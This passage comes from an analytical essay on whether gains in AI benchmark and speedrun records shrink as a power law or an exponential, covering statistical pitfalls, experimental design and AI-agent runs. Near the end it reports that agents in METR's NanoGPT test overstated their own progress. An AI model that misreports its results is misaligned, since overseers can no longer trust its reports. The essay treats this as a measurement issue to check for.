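Other reports give the scores in between. On the original set, where 48 problems counted, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives 19% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a table of results from several sources, lists 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

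*Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, from The Decoder, reports scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the corrected set. The sequence ends with GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score, which LLM Reference lists from an evaluation that Epoch AI started on 29 September 2026. The table converts each step to log-odds and may leave out small records, particularly before GPT-5 Pro.

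| System | Problem set | Score | Improvement in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | Original | about 5% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Original | 39.6% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% | 0.9 |
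| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Corrected | 100% | no finite value |

An analyst in April 2026 could have fitted both formulas to the five improvements on the original set. The best-fitting exponential makes each improvement 0.58 times the one before and implies that no system will ever get more than about 44% of the problems right. The best-fitting power law has an exponent of −1.23, which is steep enough to imply a limit too, but at about 96%. With noise of the size that Erdil and Sevilla estimated, the log-likelihood gap is 0.2 in favour of the exponential, or odds of 1.2 to 1, so the data barely help to choose between the two formulas.

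The perfect score five months later does not show which fit was better, because the correction changed the test. As many as 19 of the original problems were faulty, so the improvements may have been shrinking because systems had fewer sound problems left to solve.

The correction may also explain most of the jump from 39.6% to about 75%. A system that had solved 19 of the original problems, kept all of those points and then solved the 12 repaired ones would have risen to 31 out of 41, or 76%, without improving. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 are different configurations, so this is only an upper bound on the correction's effect.

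Even the scores on the original set are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 the organisation gave systems ten times as many tokens, the units of text they can read and write during an attempt. Two months later, the organisation found errors affecting two problems and adjusted earlier scores. One adjustment credited GPT-5 Pro with a problem that the automatic grader had marked wrong. That one extra problem changes the first two improvements from 1.00 and 0.48 to 1.18 and 0.30.

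Chance matters at this scale too. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time but eight different problems across the two runs. GPT-5.5 Pro solved one more problem than GPT-5.4 Pro. This step most suggests a nearby limit, since it is less than a third the size of the one before.

The corrected set provides even less evidence. The table contains only two measurable improvements on that set, because a score of 100% is an error rate of zero, which has no finite log-odds. Both formulas fit any two improvements exactly. The second improvement was larger than the first, but its measured size depends heavily on the one problem that Astra missed.

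Epoch AI has since moved on to harder tests. One of them, FrontierMath Erdős, requires complete, machine-checkable proofs of open problems. 量子位 reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, which is the first data point in that benchmark's history.

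## How pooling, scale and record-counting affect the answer

An analyst can learn almost nothing from four improvements about whether they shrink as a power law or exponentially. But Erdil and Sevilla had 254 benchmarks, and evidence accumulates across separate histories, so the obvious remedy is to pool them.

Pooling takes a surprising amount of data. Suppose the power law is true, with the average coefficients for benchmarks, and every history has four improvements. If each benchmark has its own rate of decline, an analyst needs about 3,800 of them before the better-fitting formula is the right one 95% of the time. If all benchmarks share one rate, about 900 are enough. (These figures, like the other worked examples below, are calculations and not published results.)

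Both numbers assume independent histories. If the evidence from every pair of histories had a correlation of 0.05, 254 histories would contain about as much information as 19 independent ones. Public measurements of AI progress often share an origin. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected 71 quantitative results, of which 52 came from METR's measurements of task length. Costa calculated that this is equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. The collection is a selective audit, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere, but its 71 results are clearly not independent observations.

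Assuming a shared rate is a bigger problem, because if the true rates differ, the pooled curve can have a form that none of the individual histories has. The assumption reduces the data needed by three quarters, and Erdil and Sevilla's benchmark fit relied on it.

### How averaging exponentials can produce a power law

The table shows two hypothetical benchmarks whose improvements shrink exponentially. With each new record, the improvement is 0.9 times the previous one on the first benchmark and 0.5 times the previous one on the second. The first improvement on each is set to 1.

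| Record number | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.5 | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

In the column of ordinary averages, the second improvement is 0.70 times the first. The later ratios of each improvement to the one before are 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84, rising as they would under a power law. A power law with an exponent of −0.64 fits these five averages slightly better than any exponential.

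The ratio rises because the fast-shrinking benchmark soon contributes almost nothing, so the average depends almost entirely on the slow one. Eventually the ratio settles at 0.9 and the average shrinks exponentially, but five improvements are too few to show this. Progress on both benchmarks has a limit, and the averaged improvements would add up to 6 if they continued forever. An analyst who trusted the fitted power law would wrongly conclude that progress has no limit, because the fitted exponent is above −1.

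With more benchmarks the imitation can be perfect. If the factors *k* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average improvement at record number *t* is

$$\int_0^1 k^{\,t-1}\,dk = \frac{1}{t},$$

which is exactly a power law with an exponent of −1.

The geometric average avoids the problem. An analyst calculates it by averaging the logarithms of the improvements and exponentiating the result. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, and the average of straight lines is also a straight line, so the geometric average of exponentials is still exponential. In the table, each geometric average is 0.67 times the one before.

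### The dispute over practice curves

Psychologists have argued about this artefact for decades. People get faster at a task as they practise, by a lot at first and then by less. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom proposed that the time *T* needed for a task falls as a power of the number of trials *N*:

$$T = B N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here *B* is the time on the first trial and α sets how quickly practice helps. The formula fitted data on many skills so well that psychologists came to treat it as a law. But much of the evidence was averaged over people or trials, and Newell and Rosenbloom recognised that a sum of exponentials with evenly spread rates would look much like a power law.

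Research on forgetting shows that the artefact can affect real data. In a 1962 experiment, Keppel and Underwood measured how quickly people forgot material on their first, second and third trials. With an ordinary average over the three trials, a power law explains 99% of the variation and an exponential explains 92%. With a geometric average, the power law explains 97% and the exponential 99%, so the choice of average reverses the result. In other experiments of the same kind, the choice of average changed how far apart the two fits were, but not which formula fitted better.

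The artefact also arises only under fairly special conditions. In simulated experiments where each of 20 people forgot exponentially, at rates that varied randomly around a common value, the averaged curve fitted a power law better than an exponential only 5% of the time. Large, systematic differences in rate are more likely to produce the artefact. Forgetting speeds up greatly from the first trial to later ones, which is why averaging over trials gave misleading results for Keppel and Underwood's data.

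Fitting each person separately does not settle the question, because the results differ between tasks. Defenders of the power law of forgetting found that it also described individual people better than an exponential did. For practice, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported in 2000 that individual learners followed exponential curves. *Refining the Law of Practice* later found evidence for a variant, the delayed exponential, in a clear majority of the task types it examined. In a delayed exponential, the exponential phase follows a slower start.

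That analysis also allowed for differences in flexibility between the formulas. A flexible formula can fit noise that a stricter one can't, so it can fit the data better without being true. When researchers tested people's memory at intervals from one minute to 28 days, an exponential fit individuals' results best, but a power law did best in a comparison that penalised flexibility.

### Why the speedrun plot escapes the artefact

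The straight line through fifty speedrun records is an average over 25 categories, so the same suspicion could apply to it. But Erdil and Sevilla took logarithms before averaging. If every category *c* followed its own exponential, with coefficients $a_c$ and $b_c$, the average at record number *t* would be

$$\frac{1}{25}\sum_{c=1}^{25}\left(a_c + b_c\,t\right) = \bar a + \bar b\,t,$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average coefficients. Plotted against *t*, this is a straight line. Plotted against ln *t*, it would bend downwards, and Erdil and Sevilla's averages did not. However much the rates differed between categories, averaging could not have produced the pattern they found.

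This argument also requires the same categories to contribute at every record number. They do for the first 50 records, because Erdil and Sevilla included only categories with at least 50. After that, categories drop out one by one, and the average can change just because it covers fewer categories.

### Benchmark histories of unequal length

The benchmark fit lacks this protection, because its histories had between 2 and 12 improvements. Suppose the improvements on every benchmark shrink exactly exponentially. Five out of every six benchmarks have three improvements, each 0.6 times the size of the one before, while the sixth has eight, each 0.9 times the size of the one before. The average history then has 3.8 improvements, the same as in the real data.

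We can now fit both formulas as Erdil and Sevilla did, with a separate general size for each benchmark and one shared rate of decline. The exponential fits badly because it applies a single factor to both kinds of benchmark. The power law fits much better because it declines steeply over the first three improvements, where most of the fast benchmarks' data lie, and gently over the next five, where only the slow ones remain. Its best-fitting exponent is −0.61, close to the −0.573 that Erdil and Sevilla estimated from real benchmarks.

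With 254 such benchmarks and the usual amount of noise, the expected log-likelihood gap is about 13 in favour of the power law, or odds of several hundred thousand to one for the wrong formula. If each benchmark has its own rate, the exponential is favoured, but only by about 1.8, or odds of about 6 to 1. Measured in log-likelihood, the false evidence from the shared rate is therefore about seven times as strong as the true evidence from the curvature.

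The direction of the bias depends on which benchmarks have longer histories. If improvements shrank quickly on the benchmarks with long histories, the pooled fit would favour the exponential instead. Either pattern is plausible. Researchers may abandon a benchmark once its improvements become too small to publish, which would give longer histories to benchmarks whose improvements shrink slowly. But a benchmark whose improvements stay large may also saturate after only a few records, leaving it with a short history.

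Erdil and Sevilla's estimates are somewhat reassuring, because they found almost no variation in the exponent between benchmarks. A more direct check would be to fit short and long histories separately. In the example, the short histories have an average exponent of −0.91 and the long one has −0.35. With 254 benchmarks, that difference would be about four standard errors, so an analyst would probably notice it. Erdil and Sevilla do not report such a comparison.

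### The same scores on three scales

An analyst has to choose a scale before fitting a formula, and that choice can determine which formula fits better. Suppose each record on a benchmark halves the error rate, starting from 40%.

| Error rate after the record | Improvement in percentage points | Improvement in log error | Improvement in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0.693 | 0.981 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.693 | 0.811 |
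| 5% | 5 | 0.693 | 0.747 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.693 | 0.719 |

The three columns describe the same systems on different scales. In percentage points, the improvements shrink exponentially by a factor of 0.5. In the logarithm of the error rate, they don't shrink. In log-odds, they shrink quickly at first and then level off, and a power law with an exponent of −0.23 fits them better than an exponential.

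The scale also changes the limit that an exponential implies. In percentage points, the remaining improvements add up to 2.5, which equals the remaining error, so the limit is a perfect score. An exponential fitted to the log-odds column implies a floor at an error rate of about 0.004%, although the rule that produced these scores has no floor above zero. Exponential decay therefore guarantees a floor above zero only on scales such as log-odds, where a perfect score is infinitely far away.

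Scores on different tests can give some evidence about which scale to use. If a scale measures capability evenly, equal gaps between systems on one test should correspond to equal gaps on another test of the same skill. Costa compared six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gap of one unit on MMLU corresponded to 0.976 units on MMLU-Pro, with a 95% interval from 0.793 to 1.159. The figure was 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms.

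This weakly supports Erdil and Sevilla's choice of log-odds. The probit, another common scale for bounded scores, did about as well, with 1.043. The new test also differs from the old one in its questions, answer options and demands on reasoning, so the gaps need not match even on a perfect scale. With six systems, Costa could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a one-to-one match. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 systems with scores on both tests.

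Changing the measure partway through a history creates a related problem. METR revised its measure of task length, and Costa compared seven systems measured under both versions. On a logarithmic scale, gaps between systems were 1.206 times as large under the new version, with an interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Enlarging every improvement by a fifth would not change the form of the decline. But joining old results to new ones without a correction would enlarge only the later improvements, making the decline look slower than it was.

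### Records that go missing

Few benchmarks have a complete list of records. Evaluators may not test every system, and a public table may leave some results out. When one record is missing, two improvements merge into one, and the record number of every later improvement drops by one.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how much this can matter. Suppose nobody had tested Gemini 3 Pro, which set the 19% record on the original version.

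| | All records | Without the 19% record |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements in log-odds | 1.00, 0.48, 0.68, 0.28, 0.09 | 1.00, 1.16, 0.28, 0.09 |
| Exponential: factor per record | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Exponential: highest possible score | 44% | 42% |
| Power law: exponent | −1.23 | −1.70 |
| Power law: highest possible score | 96% | 59% |

The first and last scores are the same in both columns, but the limit implied by the power law falls from 96% to 59%. The exponential's limit hardly moves because its improvements shrink so quickly that the limit is near the latest score in both cases. This stability isn't evidence that the exponential is more trustworthy, since systems later easily passed its limit on the corrected version of the test.

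Missing records distort the decline less if they are missing at regular intervals. If evaluators catch only every second record, an exponential with factor *k* becomes an exponential with factor *k*², and a power law keeps nearly the same exponent. But the form changes if coverage changes over time. If evaluators tested few systems early in a benchmark's history and nearly all later, the early recorded improvements would be too large compared with the later ones, and the decline would look too steep.

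Records set before anyone started keeping track cause a different distortion. If *m* early records are missing, the first improvement on the list is really number *m* + 1, and a power law becomes

$$s_t = e^a (t+m)^b.$$

With *b* at −0.573 and a complete list, the second improvement is 33% smaller than the first, and the fifth is 12% smaller than the fourth. If the first ten records are missing, those figures are 4.9% and 3.9%, and shrinkage at such a nearly constant rate looks exponential. Early records could be missing in this way from a new benchmark if its first recorded system used methods that researchers had already refined on similar tests.

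Speedruns show no sign of this distortion. Missing early records would make the estimated exponent too shallow in a short history and steeper as the history grew. Erdil and Sevilla found the opposite, a steeper exponent over the first 10 records than over the first 50. A slow first entry is a more likely cause of the steeper early exponent. The first time on a leaderboard may belong to whoever first thought of submitting a run, and if that time is slow, the first improvement is unusually large.

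### Record number, date or effort

An analyst can track progress by record number, date or effort, and the decline can take a different form for each. Sevilla's forecasts of speedruns improved when he replaced the date with the record number, but this shows only that the record number predicts better in that setting.

In the earlier random-search example of a speedrun with four independent sections, the gap between the best time after *N* attempts and the limit is typically proportional to $N^{-1/4}$. This is a power law in effort, so halving the gap takes sixteen times as many attempts.

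To convert attempts into records, we need to know how often records occur. Wergen, Volovik and colleagues (2012), in *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics*, give the standard result for independent draws from one continuous distribution. The *n*th attempt has a probability of 1/*n* of being a record, so the expected number of records after *N* attempts is about

$$\ln N + 0.577.$$

That comes to 7.5 records after a thousand attempts and 14.4 after a million. The number of records grows roughly as the logarithm of effort, so a power law in effort becomes an exponential in record number. In this example, each record multiplies the gap by about $e^{-1/4}$, or 0.78.

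Whether the gap shrinks as a power law or exponentially over time depends on how fast attempts accumulate. If players make the same number of attempts every month, the gap follows a power law in time. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, the gap is multiplied by $2^{-1/4}$, or about 0.84, each year, so it shrinks exponentially.

| Index | How the gap to the limit shrinks |
|---|---|
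| Attempts | power law |
| Record number | exponential |
| Date, with constant attempts per month | power law |
| Date, with total attempts doubling every year | exponential |

The limit is the same in every row, so an analyst who finds an exponential by date and another who finds a power law by effort may both be right, and they may agree on where progress will end.

Forecasters usually need dates, so they have to convert record numbers back into time. Erdil and Sevilla did this for speedruns by fitting the logarithm of the wait between records against the record number. If the waits in a category were getting longer, they extrapolated the trend. Otherwise they drew future waits at random from past ones, because they did not believe that waits would keep shrinking exponentially. They call the method crude, but it worked well over their eight-week horizon. Over several years, an error in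 the predicted waits could matter more than the choice between a power law and an exponential.

### Improvements too small to count

A record list contains only improvements that someone could measure and thought worth reporting. Small improvements are the most likely to be missing, and they are most common late in a history, so their absence makes improvements appear to shrink more slowly than they do.

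Rounding is the simplest case. Wergen and colleagues studied how records behave when measurements are rounded to fixed units, which turns small improvements into ties. They checked their theory on 50 years of daily temperatures from 361 American weather stations, which report whole degrees Fahrenheit. Of the days that matched or beat the previous record high for their date, only 75% beat it. For record lows the share was 78%, and the theory predicted 79%.

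The effect of rounding depends on the distribution of results. If results have a hard limit, rounding leaves only a finite number of records, because no later result can beat one in the last rounding unit before the limit. If very good results become rarer following a power law, rounding eventually makes no difference. If results are normally distributed, records continue but become less frequent.

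Wergen and colleagues studied the number of records, but their analysis also has a consequence for the size of improvements. Under a normal distribution, the true steps between records gradually shrink. Once they are much smaller than the unit of measurement, nearly every possible measured value becomes a record in turn, so nearly every measured improvement is exactly one unit even as the true improvements keep shrinking.

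A benchmark with a fixed number of questions rounds scores in the same way, because the smallest improvement it can show is one question. The last improvement on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 was a single problem, or 0.09 in log-odds.

Researchers may also set their own minimum, leaving gains too small to publish unreported until someone combines them with others, as contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun probably do. For example, suppose improvements follow an exact exponential, starting at 0.200, with each one 0.77 times the one before. Suppose also that researchers report a record only when it beats the last reported one by at least 0.05 in log-odds, which is about three quarters of a percentage point at an error rate of 18%.

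The first six improvements pass this test, and the sixth is 0.054. The seventh and eighth are too small to report separately, so they appear as one improvement of 0.074. The next three are combined into one of 0.058. All later improvements add up to slightly less than 0.05, and researchers never report them. The published history is then 0.200, 0.154, 0.119, 0.091, 0.070, 0.054, 0.074 and 0.058.

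A power law fits these eight numbers better than an exponential, with an exponent of −0.64. An analyst would conclude that the benchmark has no floor, although the systems have nearly reached one. A single history like this is only weak evidence for the power law, because the log-likelihood gap is about 0.04. But the error favours the power law on every benchmark where researchers behave this way, so pooling histories from such benchmarks would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

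Chance can create records as well as hide them. Suppose twenty equally capable systems take the same test, so their scores differ only by luck. By the 1/*n* rule, they will set about 3.6 records on average, counting the first result. If the luck is normally distributed, the typical improvements will also shrink roughly as a power law with an exponent of −0.5, as they do for any normal distribution of attempts.

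These lucky improvements are smaller on tests with more questions. With 50 questions and an error rate of 30%, the first four would typically be about 0.24, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, ignoring rounding to whole questions. The coefficients Erdil and Sevilla estimated for real benchmarks give 0.21, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.10. With 5,000 questions, the lucky improvements would be ten times smaller. Even the figures for 50 questions are probably too high, because all the systems answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises every score and does not by itself create a record.

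A record list includes only systems that beat the previous best score, so chance also affects which improvements appear and how large they look. A new system that is slightly better than the record holder may score lower through bad luck and be left off the list. If it scores higher, good luck has often inflated the improvement. This matters most when true improvements are small compared with the noise, usually late in a benchmark's history.

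The simulations of forgetting show how much such one-sided noise can bias the comparison toward a power law. When researchers added noise to the exponential curves but discarded any result below zero, the averaged curve fitted a power law better in as many as 194 of 200 simulated experiments. This rarely happened when they allowed negative results. Benchmark records differ from memory scores, so those figures do not apply to them directly. But the power law's lead over the exponential in Erdil and Sevilla's forecasts was small, and reporting thresholds, one-sided noise or unequal histories could each have produced a lead of that size even if every benchmark had followed an exponential.

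## What evidence would decide between the two

Deciding between the two formulas would require long, complete histories, re-checked records, and a comparison method chosen before anyone saw the results.

### How many histories, and how long

The table shows how much data an analyst needs if the power law is true and every benchmark follows it with the average coefficients. The second column gives the number of histories needed for an expected log-likelihood gap of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1. The actual gap can fall far below its expected value by chance, so the last column gives the number needed for the correct formula to fit better 95% of the time. These figures are calculated, and the calculations allow each history its own rate of decline.

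| Improvements per history | Histories for an expected gap of 3 | Improvements in total | Histories to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| 8 | 76 | 600 | 280 |
| 12 | 32 | 390 | 90 |
| 49 | 3 to 4 | 160 | 7 |

Longer histories help more than additional ones. Doubling the number of histories doubles the expected gap, but doubling their length from four to eight improvements multiplies it by 6.6. An exponential can match a power law over four improvements, but not over a history long enough to include both the steep start and the flat tail. An improvement in a history of 49 therefore adds about twelve times as much to the gap as one in a history of four.

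An organisation with money for twelve more records should, if it can, extend a contest that already has twelve improvements rather than start a new one. Extending the contest adds 0.22 to the expected gap, whereas a new contest with twelve improvements adds 0.09.

Real data would need to exceed these numbers. The gap depends on the square of *b*, so if improvements shrank half as steeply, an analyst would need four times as many histories. Overlap between benchmarks matters even more. At the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, any number of histories would contain at most as much information as 20 independent ones. With 20 independent histories, an analyst would identify the right formula only about 55% of the time if each had four improvements, but more than 99% of the time if each had 49.

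### Choosing the method in advance

The choice of scale can decide which formula fits better, so the analyst should commit to a scale and an index beforehand. The scale could be log-odds for error rates or the logarithm of the time for speed contests. The index for this question is the record number.

The list of candidate formulas also needs fixing. If it contains only the power law and the exponential, one of them will win even if both are wrong. At least three others belong on it:

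- constant improvements, which the later NanoGPT records resemble;
- a power law with a floor, where the analyst finds the floor by inspecting the questions and measures improvements in the error above it;
- a change of form midway, such as a power law up to some record number and an exponential after it, which is the sequence Erdil and Sevilla considered for contests that start with a surplus of effort.

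A single formula can also cover the ground between the two main candidates:

$$s_t = A\left(1+\frac{t}{m}\right)^{-\lambda m}.$$

When *m* is well below 1, this curve is nearly a power law with exponent $-\lambda m$. As *m* grows with $\lambda$ held fixed, it approaches the exponential $A e^{-\lambda t}$. An analyst can estimate *m* and report the range of values that the data allow, instead of choosing one of the two forms. The improvements add up to a finite total whenever $\lambda m$ is above 1, so the same estimate also helps show whether there is a floor.

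A flexible formula with a movable break can fit a break to noise. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress on simulated data that contained none. The method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

### Predicting several later records

Prediction is a fairer test than fit, because extra flexibility usually doesn't help a formula predict records it wasn't fitted to. Erdil and Sevilla tested predictions on benchmarks, but they held out only the last improvement in each history, and the two formulas still nearly agree on that improvement.

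Suppose an analyst fits both formulas to the first ten improvements, and the power law is true. The best-matching exponential predicts an eleventh improvement about 20% smaller than the power law's prediction, and a twentieth about a third as large as the power law's. The eleventh improvement alone adds 0.02 to the expected gap, while the eleventh to twentieth together add 2.0. This assumes that the analyst has pooled enough histories to know the coefficients well. Ten noisy improvements from one benchmark would make both predictions much less precise.

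The analyst should also score the whole forecast, including its uncertainty. A forecast can assign a probability density to every possible size of improvement, and its *log score* is the logarithm of the density it gave to the size that occurred. The difference between two formulas' total log scores is then a log-likelihood gap on new data. (Later improvements in one history share the same uncertain general size, so the forecast has to cover them jointly.)

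Squared error ignores this uncertainty. Two forecasts could have the same median while one uses the noise that Erdil and Sevilla estimated for benchmarks and the other uses less than half as much. If the next improvement is ten times the median, both forecasts have the same squared error. But that improvement was nearly 2,000 times less likely under the overconfident forecast, so its log score is lower by about 7.6. Large improvements do happen, and a forecaster who wants to know how surprising they are needs the log score.

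### Testing the method on simulated data

Psychologists who study forgetting have built tools for telling such formulas apart. *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data* (Navarro, Pitt and Myung, 2004) proposes one called landscaping. It takes the design of a real experiment, generates 1,000 artificial data sets from one formula, and fits both that formula and a rival to each set, then repeats the process with the roles swapped. If the rival fits the artificial data about as well as the formula that produced them, the experiment cannot be used to tell the two apart, however good its real results look.

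They applied this to 77 data sets with 25 designs and four formulas for forgetting. The exponential is fairly easy to separate from the hyperbolic formula, in which the odds of remembering fall as a power of time. A sum of two exponentials and a constant is harder to rule out. In one typical design, it fitted hyperbolic data nearly as well as the hyperbolic formula did, with an average log-likelihood gap of only 4.5. The hyperbolic formula fitted data simulated from the sum much worse, with an average gap of 23.5. Simulating data from only one of the formulas would not have revealed this difference.

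Depending on the pair of formulas compared, 70% to 81% of the real data sets were uninformative because both formulas commonly produce data like them. Navarro and colleagues also call it "virtually pointless" to compare formulas on three or four time intervals, about the length of a typical benchmark history.

Benchmark analysts can use landscaping almost unchanged. The simulated histories should match the real ones in length and include the suspected distortions, such as different rates of decline and a minimum size for reported improvements. In the earlier example of benchmarks with unequal histories, this check would have revealed that the evidence for the power law was false.

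Psychology's most effective remedy, adding trials, transfers less well to benchmarks. Across the 25 designs, the average log-likelihood gap had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of trials and almost none with the number of time intervals. More trials reduce the noise in each measurement of memory, and more questions would likewise make each benchmark score more precise. But some advances would still be major and others small adjustments. That variation probably accounts for much of the noise in benchmark histories, and only more improvements can average it out.

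### Choosing what to observe

Researchers can also decide which observations to make. Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues, in *Adaptive Design Optimization*, address the problem of designing experiments that tell models apart. The method picks the design *d* that maximises

$$I(M;Y\mid d) = H(M) - H(M\mid Y,d),$$

where *M* is the true model, *Y* is the outcome of the experiment and *H* measures uncertainty. In words, it picks the experiment that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is right, then updates and picks again.

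*Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, by Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, describes experiments designed to distinguish between a power law, an exponential and a hyperbolic formula for forgetting. Volunteers memorised six words, read other words aloud for up to 40 seconds and then recalled as many of the six as possible. Each experiment tested five people in turn, and the method used each person's results to choose three delays for the next. In one experiment it began with delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, then moved to 1, 11 and 36 seconds, where the formulas disagreed most given the results so far.

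The formulas started with equal probabilities, and in two of the four experiments the power law ended at 89% and 99.6%. The other two were inconclusive, with the exponential slightly ahead in one and the hyperbolic formula in the other. People's patterns of recall had differed greatly between experiments. Good design can extract more information from each observation, but people will still forget in different ways, and benchmarks may also differ from each other. *Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2024) emphasises that the method also relies on the beliefs the researcher supplies at the start.

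Researchers cannot produce a contest's thirtieth record on demand, as a psychologist can set a delay of 36 seconds, because records come only when contributors find improvements and each one depends on those before it. An organisation can still choose which contests to support, and the same reasoning favours those about to reach record numbers where the formulas give different predictions. Evaluators can also fill gaps in a contest's history by testing older systems that the public tables left out.

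### Where long histories could come from

Public optimisation contests are the most promising source of long record histories outside video games. The NanoGPT speedrun already has more than 80 records, and other contests have adopted its format. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (Veloso, Sena and colleagues, 2026) introduced one for models that learn from databases. Contributors train a small model on one graphics processor until it reaches a fixed accuracy on a database that was not in its training data.

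Its rules suit this question in two ways. The organisers compared six databases and chose the one on which real improvements were easiest to distinguish from random variation between training runs. They also keep runs that fail to reach the target within 45 minutes in the data.

However, the opening record of 305.63 seconds includes more than the training needed to reach the target. The clock stops only at a scheduled check, and the model was already well past the target at the first one. That check took about 60% of the time. Veloso and colleagues recommend that the next contributors work on the checking before the training, so the early improvements may be weak evidence of how training gets faster. The opening record also uses Muon, the optimiser invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, so the two contests' histories are not independent.

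Scales that combine many benchmarks provide longer series, but they measure something different. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This steady progress is compatible with shrinking improvements on every individual test, because researchers keep adding harder tests. If scores on one benchmark slow down near a floor, that appears as an error in the scale's predictions and not as a slowdown on the scale itself. Scores that fall further and further below the predictions would therefore be a sign of a floor.

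Archived leaderboards cover individual benchmarks, but only for short periods. Erdil and Sevilla published the data they collected from Papers with Code, so anyone can re-analyse that copy whatever happens to the site. A re-analysis could fit short and long histories separately and run the simulations described above, but it could not make the histories any longer.

A better archive would record the version of the test, the conditions of each evaluation and the resources behind each system. Much of this information is not public. In Costa's audit of 62 AI systems, 19 of the 27 closed ones had no public estimate of training compute, including every closed system released in 2026. An analyst therefore can't use compute to measure the effort behind most of the recent records.

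### Repeated runs by AI agents

AI agents could produce many histories of the same task, which no community of people will do. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs across 18 models on a variant of the NanoGPT contest. The models changed the optimiser and related settings to reach a fixed level of performance in as few training steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Most of the other models closed less than a third of it.

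How much these runs would help answer the question depends on how many improvements each one contains. If the benchmark coefficients applied, 153 independent runs with twelve improvements each would have an expected gap of about 14, which would be decisive. With four improvements each, the expected gap would be only 0.9. Prime Intellect has published 41 complete traces of the agents' work, but it selected them, so they may not be typical of the rest.

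The runs also aren't independent, because copies of one model draw on the same techniques and tend to try the same things. If 153 runs contained only as much information as 18 independent ones, the expected gap with twelve improvements per run would fall to 1.7.

An analyst would also have to re-check every record. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the seventy-eighth NanoGPT record, and the agents' own scores overstated their progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the code, but their final versions were no faster than the original. When an agent reported progress, METR re-ran its solution at least 40 times. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had real gains of about 1.5% and 1%.

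False records would bias the comparison as well as exaggerate progress. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the code. If all of them were equally fast and each had one noisy timing, about seven would set records by luck, counting the first. Like the lucky benchmark records described earlier, these would tend to resemble a power law. An unchecked collection of agent histories could therefore favour the power law even if no agent had made any progress. After checking the records, the analyst should delete the false ones and renumber the rest.

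Even checked histories may not resemble those of a research community. When METR started some runs from an older record, the agents already knew of improvements that people had made later, and at least one agent openly applied them, so part of such a history repeats human progress. METR avoided this in its main runs by starting from a record recent enough that no model showed knowledge of later improvements.

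Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that showed a different kind of dependence. Over two weeks, two agents made about 10,000 training runs. When the rules required original ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline. In another session, one agent discovered an important new method only because a restart led it to look at recent human submissions. Later sessions built on the results of earlier ones, and staff intervened about 100 times.

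A single agent may therefore run out of improvements it can find long before the task has none left. METR describes the typical agent's progress as L-shaped, with quick gains and then very few, while human contributors' returns stayed roughly steady. Such a plateau is a limit of the agent, and a better model or a person with a new idea can pass it. A community keeps gaining members and methods, so its histories need not flatten the same way.

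The newer models' gains in METR's test didn't flatten so soon. They rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget bought about the same improvement. The return on each extra dollar then falls as a power law with an exponent of −1. Improvements from one record to the next could follow a different pattern. If the number of records also grew with the logarithm of spending, each record would improve on the last by the same amount.

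Agent runs are most useful as controlled experiments. A researcher could start many copies of several models from the same code, forbid communication, log every attempt and let each run continue until it has set at least a dozen verified records. The logs would give the number of attempts over time, which is missing from published lists of speedrun and benchmark records. Halfway through, the researcher could do something no public contest allows and give a new technique to a randomly chosen half of the runs. If the form of the decline changed only in those runs, the new technique would be the likely cause.

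### Which results would favour each position

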